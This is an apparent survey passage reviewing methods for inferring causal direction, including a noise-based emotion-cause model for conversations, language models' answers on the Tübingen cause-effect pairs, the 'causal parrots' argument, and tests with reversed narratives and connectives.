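These results also extend beyond pairs of variables. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) proves that if the causal direction between two variables can be recovered in a class of models, larger graphs can be too. Chen and colleagues assert such an extension for conversations but don't prove it. The theorem would support them only if direction could be recovered in their two-variable case, and it can't be for linear equations with arbitrary Gaussian noise.

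### The four rules and their proof

Chen and colleagues state four rules for a pair of utterances X and Y. They fit each utterance from the other and check whether the residual is independent of the variable used for the fit.

| Residual of X independent of Y? | Residual of Y independent of X? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Y → X |
| No | Yes | X → Y |
| No | No | A hidden variable L causes both |
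| Yes | Yes | X and Y both cause a third variable L |

The conclusions Y → X and X → Y are standard, but the other two are too strong. When neither direction fits, Hoyer and colleagues conclude only that the data come from something more complex than their model. A hidden common cause could explain this, but so could noise that grows with the cause. When both directions fit and the variables are dependent, they conclude that the data cannot settle the direction, as in the Gaussian example. Two variables whose only connection is a common effect are independent, so they pass both tests, but so do two unrelated variables.

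None of the four rules covers an intermediate variable. In a linear chain A → B → C, fitting C from A alone leaves a residual made up of the noise of B and C, which is independent of A. The rules then return A → C, which is correct but doesn't show whether A causes C directly or indirectly. Fitting C from both A and B would distinguish the two cases, because the coefficient of A would be zero if its effect were only indirect. An example in the paper includes the other utterances in each fit, though the rules mention only two utterances.

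The proof of the rules has a more basic flaw. It assumes that the slope for fitting X from Y is λ and the slope for fitting Y from X is 1/λ, but least-squares slopes are reciprocals only when the correlation is perfect. In the coin example they are 1 and 1/2. The proof then assumes that the true model is X = kY + E_X and sets λ = k. The residuals become E_X, which is independent of Y, and −E_X/k, which depends on X because X contains E_X. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, so it would also prove that direction can be recovered from two Gaussian variables, which is false.

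With reciprocal slopes, the inferred direction depends on which line one fits first. In the Gaussian version of the example, the slope of X on Y is 1, so its reciprocal is also 1. The residuals are E and −E, and the rules return Y → X. If one instead starts with the slope of Y on X, which is 1/2, and uses its reciprocal, 2, for the other fit, the rules return X → Y. This is because the residual of Y is then (Y − E)/2, which is independent of X, while the residual of X is E − Y, which depends on Y. The proof is circular because setting λ = k means starting from the line for the true direction.

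Two separate least-squares fits would fix the argument for linear models with non-Gaussian noise. In their companion paper, Chen, Liao and colleagues give the two slopes different symbols, but the residuals they write down are still correct only if the slopes are reciprocals.

### From equations to a neural network

The trained model does not run these independence tests. It uses an autoencoder, a network that turns its input into another representation and then rebuilds the input from it. Let H be a table with one row of numbers for each utterance, and let Aᵢₜ be the strength with which utterance i influences utterance t. The equations for the whole conversation are then H = AᵀH + E, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Rearranging gives E = (I − Aᵀ)H and H = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹E. Chen and colleagues wrap each of these in a neural network:

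E = f((I − Aᵀ)H)
Ĥ = g((I − Aᵀ)⁻¹E)

The calculation runs in five steps.

1. A version of RoBERTa, already trained to recognise emotions, turns each utterance into a row of H.
2. A fixed layout, which the researchers call a skeleton, lists which utterances may influence which others.
3. An attention mechanism gives each permitted influence a weight. These weights make up A.
4. The encoder f subtracts the weighted causes from each utterance and turns the remainder into E.
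5. The decoder g adds the influences back and produces Ĥ, a new representation of each utterance. A module taken from RANK-CP then uses these representations to predict the emotion-cause pairs.

For example, suppose that three utterances form a chain with weights of 0.8, that each utterance is a single number, and that f and g leave their inputs unchanged. Let H = (1, 0.5, 1). The encoder leaves the first number alone, subtracts 0.8 × 1 from the second and subtracts 0.8 × 0.5 from the third, which gives E = (1, −0.3, 0.6). The decoder rebuilds the third number as 0.64 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.6 = 1. The weight 0.64 is the indirect influence of the first utterance on the third, and it appears in (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ even though A has a zero for that pair.

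Rebuilding the input cannot identify the direction of causation. In the same example, if all the arrows ran from later utterances to earlier ones with the same weights, the encoder would give E = (0.6, −0.3, 1), and the decoder would again return (1, 0.5, 1) exactly. In theory, the independence of the noise terms should distinguish the two versions, but the training objective of Chen and colleagues has no term that rewards independence. One part compares the emotions predicted from Ĥ with those predicted from H, and the rest rewards correct predictions of the labelled pairs. Any information about direction therefore has to come mainly from the labels and the skeleton.

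The design closely resembles DAG-GNN, a method for numerical data that Yu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *DAG-GNN*, had introduced. As the survey *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021) explains, DAG-GNN uses the same pair of matrices but adds a constraint that excludes loops:

tr[(I + αA∘A)ᵈ] − d = 0

Here d is the number of variables, A∘A squares each entry of A, α is a positive constant, and tr adds up the entries on the main diagonal. Any loop in the graph makes the left side positive.

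Yu and colleagues learn one graph from many samples of the same variables, and Shimizu and colleagues also assume many observations with the same coefficients. Conversations do not provide such data. The third utterance of one conversation is not the same variable as the third utterance of another, and Chen and colleagues compute a new A for each conversation. Without repeated measurements, we cannot check whether a particular residual is independent of a particular utterance.

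There is also a conflict with the assumption that the noise is independent. If E stands for a speaker's desires and experiences, the noise terms of two remarks by the same speaker will often be related. Poria and colleagues put about 10% of the emotional utterances in RECCON in a category for emotions that come mainly from the speaker's existing stable mood, and another 11% in a mixed category where this mood combines with the other speaker's influence.

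### Synthetic conversations

Since nobody can observe a speaker's implicit causes, Chen and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which they knew the noise. They kept the number of utterances and the labelled pairs from RECCON but replaced each utterance with 50 numbers. The noise was Gaussian with a variance of 1 and a mean of 1 for emotional utterances and −1 for the others. Labelled causes had weights between 0.7 and 1, and unlabelled earlier utterances between 0 and 0.3. They also made a version with a small amount of extra noise.

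This is a poor test of inferring direction from residuals. Once we know which utterances are emotional, the noise is Gaussian, which is the one linear case where residual independence cannot be used to infer the direction. The equal variances could identify the direction by Peters and Bühlmann's theorem, but the four rules do not use them. Pooling the two kinds of utterance gives a mildly non-Gaussian distribution, but the noise terms are then independent only if the emotions of different utterances are unrelated, which is unlikely within a conversation.

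The researchers used the dataset mainly to compare the model's E with the true noise. In a two-dimensional plot, both formed three clusters: emotional utterances, other utterances and the padding used to fill short conversations. The match shows that E preserves the difference between emotional and other utterances, but a model could do this while getting every arrow wrong. Chen, Liao and colleagues later reported that, in finding the labelled pairs in these data, DAG-ERC had an F1 of 79.9 and the best version of the noise model had 82.1. This is a small gain, given that the data were built to follow the noise model's equations.

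### Fewer reversed pairs

On real dialogues, the noise model did far better than earlier systems in the tests with false pairs. The table gives the figures for true and false pairs and the difference between them. The companion paper adds results for two skeletons that allow influence in both directions and a newer model that treats the noise as random draws.

| Model | Reversal | Chain | Common cause |
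|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-ERC | 71.5 / 68.2 (+3.3) | 72.4 / 64.2 (+8.2) | 69.3 / 66.1 (+3.2) |
| Noise model, earlier utterances only | 76.2 / 46.1 (+30.1) | 73.8 / 41.9 (+31.9) | 77.2 / 48.6 (+28.6) |
| Noise model, nearby utterances both ways | 75.8 / 44.1 (+31.7) | 73.4 / 43.9 (+29.5) | 75.1 / 46.2 (+28.9) |
| Noise model, all utterances both ways | 75.9 / 44.9 (+31.0) | 72.4 / 44.8 (+27.6) | 76.6 / 42.3 (+34.3) |
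| Companion model | 77.5 / 40.8 (+36.7) | 76.5 / 39.7 (+36.8) | 77.9 / 45.5 (+32.4) |

In the reversal test, d′ rose from about 0.1 for DAG-ERC to 0.8 for the noise model with the same skeleton, if the figures are acceptance rates. If they are F1 scores, d′ does not apply, but the change is still large. F1 rose much less, from 70.4 to 73.2, on the ordinary task of finding emotion-cause pairs in the DailyDialog part of RECCON.

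The main version of the noise model passes information only from earlier utterances to later ones. Utterance order alone is enough to reject every reversed pair in RECCON, so the improvement might come from this built-in order rather than from learned causes.

DAG-ERC has that constraint too, but its figure for reversed pairs is much higher. *Directed Acyclic Graph Network for Conversational Emotion Recognition* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to recognise emotions, and excluded messages from later utterances because what someone says later should not affect an emotion already expressed. This rule controls which utterances contribute to a representation, but a separate module can still compare two finished representations and label the later utterance as the cause. A one-way network is therefore not enough to produce the improvement.

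A one-way skeleton does not seem necessary either, since the versions with two-way skeletons have slightly lower figures for reversed pairs than the one-way version. But Chen, Liao and colleagues describe these models inconsistently, saying elsewhere in the paper that the noise models have a strict one-way constraint, without exempting any version. The published equations also fail when every utterance can influence every other. The attention weights on the causes of each utterance add up to 1, so every row of I − Aᵀ adds up to 0, and the matrix has no inverse. The software must differ from the equations, perhaps by imposing an order.

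The noise equations might instead help by treating the two utterances differently. Subtracting a cause from its effect gives the later module a cue that similarity alone lacks, whether or not the noise is independent. In explaining their bungee-jumping example, Chen, Liao and colleagues similarly say that the difference between the two embeddings (the rows of H) will be closer to the effect than to the cause, and that this shows the direction of causation. However, the size of the difference is the same whichever utterance is the cause. Which embedding it is closer to depends on properties such as the embeddings' lengths, not on a test of independence.

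An ablation, which removes one part of a model at a time, could separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues ran several but reported only the ordinary F1. Replacing the decoder with a simple linear layer lowered F1 by 2.1 to 4.1 points, and allowing influence from later utterances in the one-way skeletons lowered it by about 2 points. They did not repeat the reversal test on any of the ablated models. The improvement in that test is therefore good evidence that the whole system rejects more reversed pairs, but only weak evidence that it learned the direction from independent noise.

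### Hidden common causes

Chen and colleagues admit that their method cannot distinguish Uᵢ → Uⱼ from Uᵢ ← L → Uⱼ when L is unobserved. This contradicts their own rule for recognising hidden common causes. The theorem of Shimizu and colleagues assumes there are no hidden common causes, and Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen (2006), in *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, had to treat them as a separate problem.

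The noise terms do seem to help with the speaker's background, the known common cause in the dialogues that GPT-4 wrote. In the simplest design, DAG-ERC wrongly linked the second utterance to the fourth 247 times. The noise model with DAG-ERC's skeleton did so 176 times, and the companion model did so 155 times. Chen, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a significant bias remains.

They propose detecting hidden causes by intervention. If no hidden variable affects both Uᵢ and Uⱼ, then setting Uᵢ to some value should change Uⱼ as much as one would expect from observing that value. They consider this impractical, partly because they cannot compute the probabilities of such long lists of numbers. For dialogues written by GPT-4, an experimenter could at least replace one utterance, have GPT-4 regenerate the next one, and compare the replies.

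### Direction from a language model's predictions

A newer method gets the direction from the probabilities that a language model gives to sequences. Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, applied it to records such as the alarms from two devices during a single outage. They compare two scores:

S(X → Y) = −log P(X) − log P(Y | X)
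S(Y → X) = −log P(Y) − log P(X | Y)

The method picks the direction with the lower score, which means the higher probability. With exact probabilities, the two scores would always be equal, for the same reason that the table of weather stations can be factored in two ways. They differ here because a language model reads from left to right, and its predictions for the two orders need not agree. The method relies on the model predicting an effect after its cause more easily than a cause after its effect. This is a plausible rule of thumb, but the researchers do not prove that it always works.

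The symbols in the sequences carry no meaning, so the model cannot use remembered statements about causes. The researchers average the scores over 1,111 random replacements of the symbols to remove any preference for particular letters. They also write each sequence twice so that the model can pick up the pattern before it predicts the second copy.

On artificial sequences, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, found the right direction 92% of the time. Accuracy was 79% for the shortest sequences and 99% for those of about 150 symbols. When Llama models were asked directly for the direction, even one with 70 billion parameters was right only about half the time. The artificial data favour the method because a fixed procedure computes each effect from its cause without randomness.

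On four sets of real computer-monitoring data, accuracy ranged from 61% to 78%, or about 35 of the 49 pairs overall. These figures come from the paper's main results table; its text gives somewhat different ones. A time-series version of Shimizu and colleagues' method scored between 36% and 57% on the same pairs, even though it had the original measurements rather than short strings of symbols.

The method assumes that one sequence directly causes the other. It always returns a direction, even for unrelated sequences or two effects of a common cause. Prasad and colleagues also left out pairs connected only through intermediate variables. Applying the method to real dialogue would raise a further problem, because language models learn that answers usually follow questions. A model would probably give the original order of two utterances a higher probability whether or not the first had caused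 the emotion in the second.

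## Naming the cause among familiar variables

Prasad and colleagues gave language models sequences of meaningless symbols. Other researchers give a model the names of two familiar variables, such as "altitude" and "temperature", without any measurements, and ask which causes which. Language models have done much better on these questions than the 2023 models did on reversed pairs in dialogue. Researchers disagree about what a correct answer shows, because the answer may have appeared in the model's training text.

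### The Tübingen pairs

The questions usually come from the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection that Mooij and colleagues put together to test statistical methods. Each item is a table of measurements of two variables, one of which causes the other. The first version had 100 pairs from 37 data sets, and the collection later grew to 108. The researchers settled the true direction of each pair by argument and wrote out their justification.

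Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave the model only the variables' names, without the measurements. They inserted the names into a fixed sentence and had the model either choose between options or answer yes or no. Ma (2024), in *Causal Inference with Large Language Model*, lists their yes-or-no results for eleven OpenAI models. Eight older models, including the original GPT-3 model davinci, scored between 48% and 51%, which is about chance. Three later models scored much higher, with text-davinci-002 at 79%, text-davinci-003 at 82% and GPT-3.5-Turbo at 81%.

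The older models were presumably also trained on plenty of text about altitude and temperature, so they may have lacked training in answering questions rather than the knowledge. A model that always answers yes would also score 50% if the test asks about both directions equally often. The differences among the top three scores could easily be due to chance. With 108 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 82% runs from about 75% to 89%, and it should be wider because many pairs come from the same data set.

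Statistical methods that use the measurements and ignore the names have reached a similar level. *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2023) reports 82% for the best method on 99 of the pairs. That method extends the residual test of Hoyer and colleagues by letting the size of the noise vary with the cause. The comparison is rough because the score gives less weight to pairs from the same data set. Ma describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as better than the best statistical methods, but the listed scores stop at GPT-3.5-Turbo and are only level with the 82%.

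The models did worse on specialist vocabulary. On 100 pairs from a medical graph of neuropathic pain, text-davinci-003 was right only 55% of the time, GPT-3.5-Turbo 71% and GPT-4 78%. Rewording the prompt raised GPT-4 to 84%.

### Choosing between two directions

A forced choice asks the model which of two directions is correct, which removes the effects of both association and a readiness to say yes. Suppose a model's evidence for "X causes Y" is the sum of the strength of the association between X and Y, a bonus if the direction is the true one, and random noise. In a yes-or-no test, the model accepts a statement if this sum passes a threshold, so a strong association can lead it to accept both directions. In a forced choice, the model picks the direction with the larger sum. The association and any readiness to say yes add equally to both sums, so they don't affect which direction it picks.

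The difference can be large. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the bonus is 1.3, and the association varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 3. The total evidence then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, so d′ in the yes-or-no test is 1.3/3.16, or about 0.41. Such a model might accept 90% of true pairs and 81% of reversed ones. In a forced choice, the difference between the two totals averages 1.3 with a standard deviation of √2, so the same model is right 82% of the time.

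A model can therefore score well on familiar pairs and still have near-equal acceptance rates in dialogue. But this probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4's trouble with dialogue. Its d′ there was about 0.17, and a model with that d′ would reach 82% in a forced choice only if the association varied about 7.5 times as much as the noise. Where the answer comes from probably matters more. The model can recall that altitude affects temperature because many texts state it, but it has to work out which remark in a new conversation made a speaker happy because no text states that.

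A forced choice also hides unsupported causal claims, because it presupposes that one variable causes the other. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) describes 1,000 medical scenarios in which the information given did not support any causal link. All the models tested inferred causal links anyway. The prompt in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) offers "no causal relationship" and "do not know" as well as the two directions. This exposes unsupported links, but the results again depend on how readily a model says yes to a link, since it has to decide how much evidence is enough.

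The order of the names can matter too. In *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Liu and Song (2024) noticed that models given a table of data often treated the first column as the cause of the second and the second as the cause of the third. They shuffled the columns to keep their order from affecting the scores.

### Memory of the benchmark

Kıcıman and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had already seen the Tübingen pairs. They gave it part of the table and asked for the rest, and it recovered 61%, according to *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 had almost certainly seen the benchmark in training, but the test does not establish whether it used this memory when asked about a single pair.

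Results on another benchmark suggest that a model may fail to use such a memory. The benchmark's graph, Earthquake, links a burglar alarm to the burglaries and earthquakes that may set it off, and to calls from two people named John and Mary. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested models such as GPT-4 on well-known graphs. When given this graph's name and variables, GPT-4 reproduced every link without error. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, asked GPT-4 about two of the variables at a time. It either denied a connection or said it could not tell whether John or Mary would call because it knew nothing about them. If GPT-4 remembered the graph, it did not use that memory to answer these questions.

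Many newer models have also memorized small, famous graphs. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports an audit in which open models listed the variables of benchmark graphs. All five larger models named at least six of the seven variables in one graph, but only two of the seven small models did. On a graph of 15 variables, the larger models Qwen3-32B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B named only seven to nine.

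### The causal parrots argument

A model can answer from memory without having memorized the benchmark. It may never have seen the Tübingen table but have read many times that mountains are cold. Zečević and colleagues argue, in four steps, that recall of such statements accounts for every correct causal answer a language model gives.

1. Observations of a system do not determine what an intervention in it would do, unless one adds causal assumptions. This is a theorem, and it seems to rule out learning causation from passively collected data, however large the model.
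2. Text contains more than observations. An encyclopedia article on altitude states the causal fact outright, so the missing assumptions are themselves part of the data.
3. Statements of causal facts correlate with the questions that people ask about them. A model trained to predict text is rewarded for learning these correlations.
4. A model can therefore give the right answer by repeating the statement that best fits the question. It needs no model of how altitude acts on temperature.

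Zečević and colleagues illustrate the second step with chocolate and Nobel prizes. Suppose half of all countries are rich. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and one fair coin lands heads, and it wins many prizes if it is rich and a second fair coin lands heads. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, but half of the chocolate-eating ones do. Forcing a country to eat chocolate would not make it rich, so its chance of winning many prizes would stay at a quarter. A reader could not learn this from a table of chocolate and prizes alone. Suppose a second source of data has only one variable, a drawing of the graph chocolate ← wealth → prizes. Anyone who sees the drawing knows that chocolate has no effect on prizes. Zečević and colleagues call a structural causal model of such a source a "meta" model, because observation alone is enough to answer questions about interventions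 in another system.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth shows only that a model can succeed by repetition, and the researchers conjecture that it always does. To prove this, they would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the training text, show that repeating those facts minimises the training error, and show that models do give those facts as answers. They consider the first two infeasible and test only the third. That test cannot settle the question, because a correct answer could come from repetition or from reasoning.

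They tested GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT and Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. One pair was altitude and temperature, which they presented in both orders and in five wordings. Three wordings are only about whether the two are related, so the right answer is yes in either order. For the other two, such as "Does X cause Y?", the right answer depends on the order. The published averages imply that Luminous accepted only the true direction in both of these wordings, and that each of the other models did so in one of them. No model accepted only the false direction.

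Ten questions per model are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the models knowing the direction for this pair. On four larger graphs, GPT-4's average F1 scores were between 0.51 and 0.64, which Zečević and colleagues take as a sign of weakness. Those averages include the three undirected wordings, where a correct "yes" to the reversed order counts as an error.

### Whether a repeated fact is knowledge of direction

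A model that only recites can still pass a swapped-direction test on familiar pairs, which a model with only symmetric associations cannot do reliably. Zečević and colleagues accept much of this. They call a model causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right fact about an intervention, wherever that fact comes from. They also compare the models to people, who recall that high places are cold without consulting weather records.

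The LessWrong post *are llms on the path to agi* argues that a system that has learned only statistical patterns can learn when to write out causal reasoning, and that what it writes may then be sound. The post also concedes that GPT-4's correct answers are essentially no evidence either way about whether anything inside it reasons causally. Srivastava and colleagues reply on practical grounds that most scientific studies combine known variables with new ones, so a model that had only memorised the known links would still save a scientist work.

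Repetition has two obvious limits. It fails for pairs that nobody has written about, and it ignores circumstances. There is some evidence on both.

Pair 85 of the Tübingen collection links the week of measurement, from 1 to 14, with the protein content of cows' milk. Zečević and colleagues cite it to show that a high score on the collection is meaningless, but it could also support the view that a high score means something. Few texts are likely to discuss this pair, yet the answer is easy because the protein in milk cannot change what week it is. A model that has learned that dates, ages and altitudes are rarely effects could answer many questions about pairs it had never read about. That would take more than repeating a fact, but less than a model of how milk changes over time.

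They also point out that Mooij and colleagues do not guarantee that every listed direction is correct. Wrong labels would mainly lower the score of a model that knew the right answers, unless it had also memorised the labels.

Feng, Qu and colleagues took 100 well-supported causal statements from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from the web, and added short scenarios describing the circumstances. For example, rain causes flooding in a monsoon, but not when a light shower falls on a well-drained city. GPT-4o accepted 98% of the statements on their own and 60% when the scenario weakened the link. So it does not just repeat the general statement, although it had also written the scenarios.

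### Counts in training text

If models repeat what they have read, their answers should depend on how often their training text states each causal direction. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models because the training text isn't public. Feng, Qu and colleagues used two open models with public training text, OLMo-7b-Instruct and BLOOM-7b1, and counted exact phrases of the form "A causes B" in that text.

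In OLMo's training text, "smoking causes lung cancer" occurs 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across all the relations checked in the two collections, the correct statement was on average 12 times as common as the incorrect one. These counts are crude because they miss every other way of stating the link, and an exact phrase can occur inside a denial, as in "nobody thinks that lung cancer causes smoking". A looser search for the incorrect statement, using only the terms "lung cancer", "causes" and "smoking", also finds sentences such as "the causes of lung cancer can be smoking", which state the correct direction.

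The researchers then ran a swapped-direction test on 1,900 relations from ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge, and 814 from CauseNet. For each relation, they asked "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?" They grouped the relations by how often they were mentioned, and accuracy was generally higher in the groups with more mentions. For OLMo, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.87 on ConceptNet and 0.95 on CauseNet. For BLOOM, it was 0.90 and 0.69.

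Correlations between group averages are usually much higher than correlations between individual items, so these figures overstate how well frequency predicts the answer for a single pair. Frequent relations also tend to involve common words and simple ideas, which may make them easier regardless of how often they appear.

An experiment with invented words avoids this second problem. The researchers made up 100 causal relations between terms such as "blaonge" and "goloneke" and inserted them into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. They then fine-tuned OLMo on the documents, and its accuracy rose with the number of insertions. In another version, every correct statement appeared 1,000 times and the reversed statement between 0 and 1,000 times. OLMo gave fewer "yes" answers for the correct direction as the reversed statements became more common.

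This is good evidence for part of the parrot hypothesis, since the model had no other source of information about these words. It is also evidence that a model can learn the direction of causation from text, because an association between "blaonge" and "goloneke" would not distinguish cause from effect. The experiment does not show whether models can name the cause in pairs whose causal relation no text has stated.

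### New and invented variables

A question with invented names, such as "Does bryoto cause nienet?", has no right answer without further information, so Cai and colleagues supplied numerical data. They used nine data sets with known causal graphs, on subjects such as the heights of parents and children, and varied what the model received. In one condition, they rearranged the data to fit the reversed graph but left the names unchanged. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's F1 for finding the causal links, averaged over the nine data sets.

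| What the model received | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Real names and data | 0.69 |
| Real names only | 0.70 |
| Invented names and data | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.25 |
| Real names and reversed data, scored on the original graph | 0.67 |
| Real names and reversed data, scored on the reversed graph | 0.23 |

Only the names helped. Adding the data to them made no difference on average, and with invented names, providing the data was no better than providing none. When the data contradicted the names, GPT-4 Turbo mostly kept to the names. This can be reasonable, since a person who saw figures in which children's heights seemed to determine their fathers' heights would suspect that someone had swapped the columns. The failure with invented names is harder to excuse, although numerical data are not always enough to determine the direction of causation.

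Newer models still do worse without familiar variable names. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the variable names in causal questions with placeholders and left the rest of each question unchanged. Across nine leading models from 2024 to 2026, accuracy fell by 29.6 points on CRASS, which asks "what if" questions about everyday situations, and by 18 points on e-CARE, which asks about everyday causes and effects. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning without familiar words.

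The conclusion is too strong for these two sets. Removing the words for the events makes a question about everyday causes partly unanswerable, and people would do worse too. On CLadder, where the question states the causal graph and the probabilities, a group of smaller models lost only 7.6 points. The loss almost vanished on CLadder questions that already used made-up words. This means the drop comes from losing familiar meanings, not from the placeholders themselves.

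Another approach keeps the meaning but uses graphs newer than the model. Feng, Qu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Romanou and colleagues in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal links between events from after January 2022 than on earlier ones. Srivastava and colleagues collected four graphs published after the training cutoff of the models they tested. A method that builds the graph from a language model's answers had an F1 of 0.54 on one about Alzheimer's disease, with 11 variables and 19 links, compared with 0.93 on Asia, a famous medical graph from the 1980s.

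Part of this gap probably comes from memory, but the newer graph is also harder. The five experts who drew it disagreed widely, and the final version kept any link that at least two of them supported. F1 also counts missing and extra links, so the fall from 0.93 to 0.54 does not measure how often the model reversed a link.

Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, report whether models found a link separately from whether they got its direction right. They used 26 published graphs and gave the variables new names that kept the meaning, so that "asia" in the medical graph became "endemic_travel". The new names make the benchmark harder to recognise, but the models can still use general knowledge. They combined the answers of three small models from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini). Together, the models found 60% of the true links and gave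 the right direction for 96% of those. Only 7% of the false links they proposed were true links with the direction reversed. Statistical algorithms with 10,000 rows of data found more of the links (80%) but got the direction right for only 77% of them.

The 96% is high for small, cheap models and far above what a model with only associations could achieve, but it applies only to links that the models proposed, which are probably the more familiar ones. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the new names and descriptions after reading each graph's definition, so its wording may have hinted at the direction. An audit found no relation between such hints and how much the language models' answers helped the statistical algorithms, but it did not check whether the hints were related to the models' accuracy on direction.

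No one appears to have published a comparable test of causal direction on the strongest models of late 2026 with variables that became known only after the models were trained.

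## Reading direction from a text that tells the effect first

A model can often name the cause among familiar variables because it has read about them before. When a text itself states the causal link, the model could take the direction from the text instead. But a writer can put the two events in either order:

- Heavy rain fell, so the river flooded.
- The river flooded because heavy rain had fallen.

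In both sentences, the rain causes the flood and comes before it. The sentences differ only in which event is mentioned first.

A model that doesn't follow the meaning could take the event mentioned first as the cause, take the event that happened first as the cause, or ignore the text and answer from prior knowledge. The table gives the answer each of these shortcuts would produce for four sentences.

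| Sentence | Correct reading | Earlier-mentioned event as cause | Earlier-occurring event as cause | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain fell, so the river flooded. | rain → flood | rain → flood | rain → flood | rain → flood |
| The river flooded because heavy rain had fallen. | rain → flood | flood → rain | rain → flood | rain → flood |
| The bus arrived after Ann had opened her book. | no causal link | bus → book | book → bus | no causal link |
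| Heavy rain fell, so the river dried up. | rain → dry river | rain → dry river | rain → dry river | no causal link |

Every shortcut gives the right answer for the plain "so" sentence about the flood, so a test made up of such sentences could not detect any of them. Telling the effect first can reveal that a model relies on order of mention, but not that it relies on order of occurrence, because the cause still happens before the effect. To detect reliance on order of occurrence, a test needs events that follow one another without any causal link.

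### So, because, then and after

*ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) includes such events among its 600 pairs of short English sentences. A third of the pairs were meant to be causal, a third only successive in time, and a third related only in topic. The researchers joined each pair with "so", "because", "then" and "after", in both orders, which gave 4,800 items. Fifteen native speakers rated how acceptable each item was, and the best-rated connective became the correct answer. For example, "Martina has been vaccinated" followed by "Martina has less chance of getting the flu" calls for "so", and the reverse order calls for "because".

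The researchers also checked how strongly the words in the two sentences were associated in a large collection of web text. They found no significant difference between the causal, temporal and unrelated pairs, so a model could not pick out the causal pairs by word association alone.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even the best, GPT-4o, struggled to reach 80% accuracy, where choosing at random among the four connectives would give 25%. The models tended to confuse temporal with causal relations, and their accuracy depended strongly on the order of the events. The open models did better when the researchers measured which connective made the sentence most predictable to the model instead of asking it to choose.

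Some of these confusions are harmless. Using "then" for a causal pair is accurate because a cause comes before its effect, though "then" is less informative than "so". Using "so" for two events that are only sequential is an error, and overall accuracy does not distinguish between the two cases. The models also had to supply the connective themselves, which tests their knowledge of everyday events at least as much as their reading.

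*WUGNECTIVES* (2025) describes a test closer to reading, in which 17 models had to draw conclusions about invented things from the connective in a sentence. On the class of connectives that includes "because", 13 of the models were at least 5 percentage points above chance. Results on connectives of time were inconsistent, and some of the correct answers may not show that a model understood the connective. Ten of the twelve connectives that mean one event came before another can only stand between the two events, with the earlier event first, so a model could get these right just by naming whichever event the sentence mentions first. The fine-tuning texts in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) include both "X happened before Y" and "Y happened after X", so the event mentioned first is not always the earlier one.

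### Stories told backwards

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024), Yamin, Gupta and colleagues tested whether models could follow a chain of causes through a whole story. The latest version, retitled *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (2026), still uses models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. The main experiment had three steps.

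1. A language model listed hundreds of everyday events. The researchers drew between 4 and 20 of them at random and arranged them in a chain.
2. For each link in the chain, the language model wrote a sentence that made clear that the second event would not have happened without the first. In forward stories, the cause came first in each sentence and the sentences followed the chain. In reversed stories, the effect came first and the sentences ran from the end of the chain to the beginning.
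3. The researchers gave a model the story without the chain and asked whether one event had caused another, counting indirect causes as causes.

In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which makes a charity fundraiser possible. The reversed story describes the same causal links but starts with the fundraiser and ends with the exhibition. A careful reader can follow such stories. Three graduate students who had not seen the chains read 150 of the roughly 2,500 stories and identified the correct order more than 98% of the time.

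GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on reversed ones. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it worked examples made little difference, even though one of the examples told the effect first. Its accuracy on reversed stories also tended to fall as the chains grew longer.

If GPT-4o had always taken the earlier-mentioned event as the cause, it would have scored 100% on forward stories and 0% on reversed ones. The accuracy scale in the published plot starts at about 40%, so GPT-4o scored well above 0% on reversed stories, and order of mention influenced its answers without determining them. A wrong answer may also mean that GPT-4o denied a causal link rather than reversed it. Yamin and colleagues write that the models often took the earlier event as the cause, but confirming this would take separate acceptance rates for "A caused B" and "B caused A" rather than overall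 accuracy.

Longer chains are harder for another reason. A chain of 4 events contains 6 cause-effect pairs, and the story states 3 of them directly. A chain of 20 events contains 190 pairs, but the story states only 19. The model has to work out the rest by joining links. In a forward story, the order of mention gives the right answer for all 190 pairs without any joining, so high accuracy there is weak evidence that the model followed the chain, and reversed stories are a better test.

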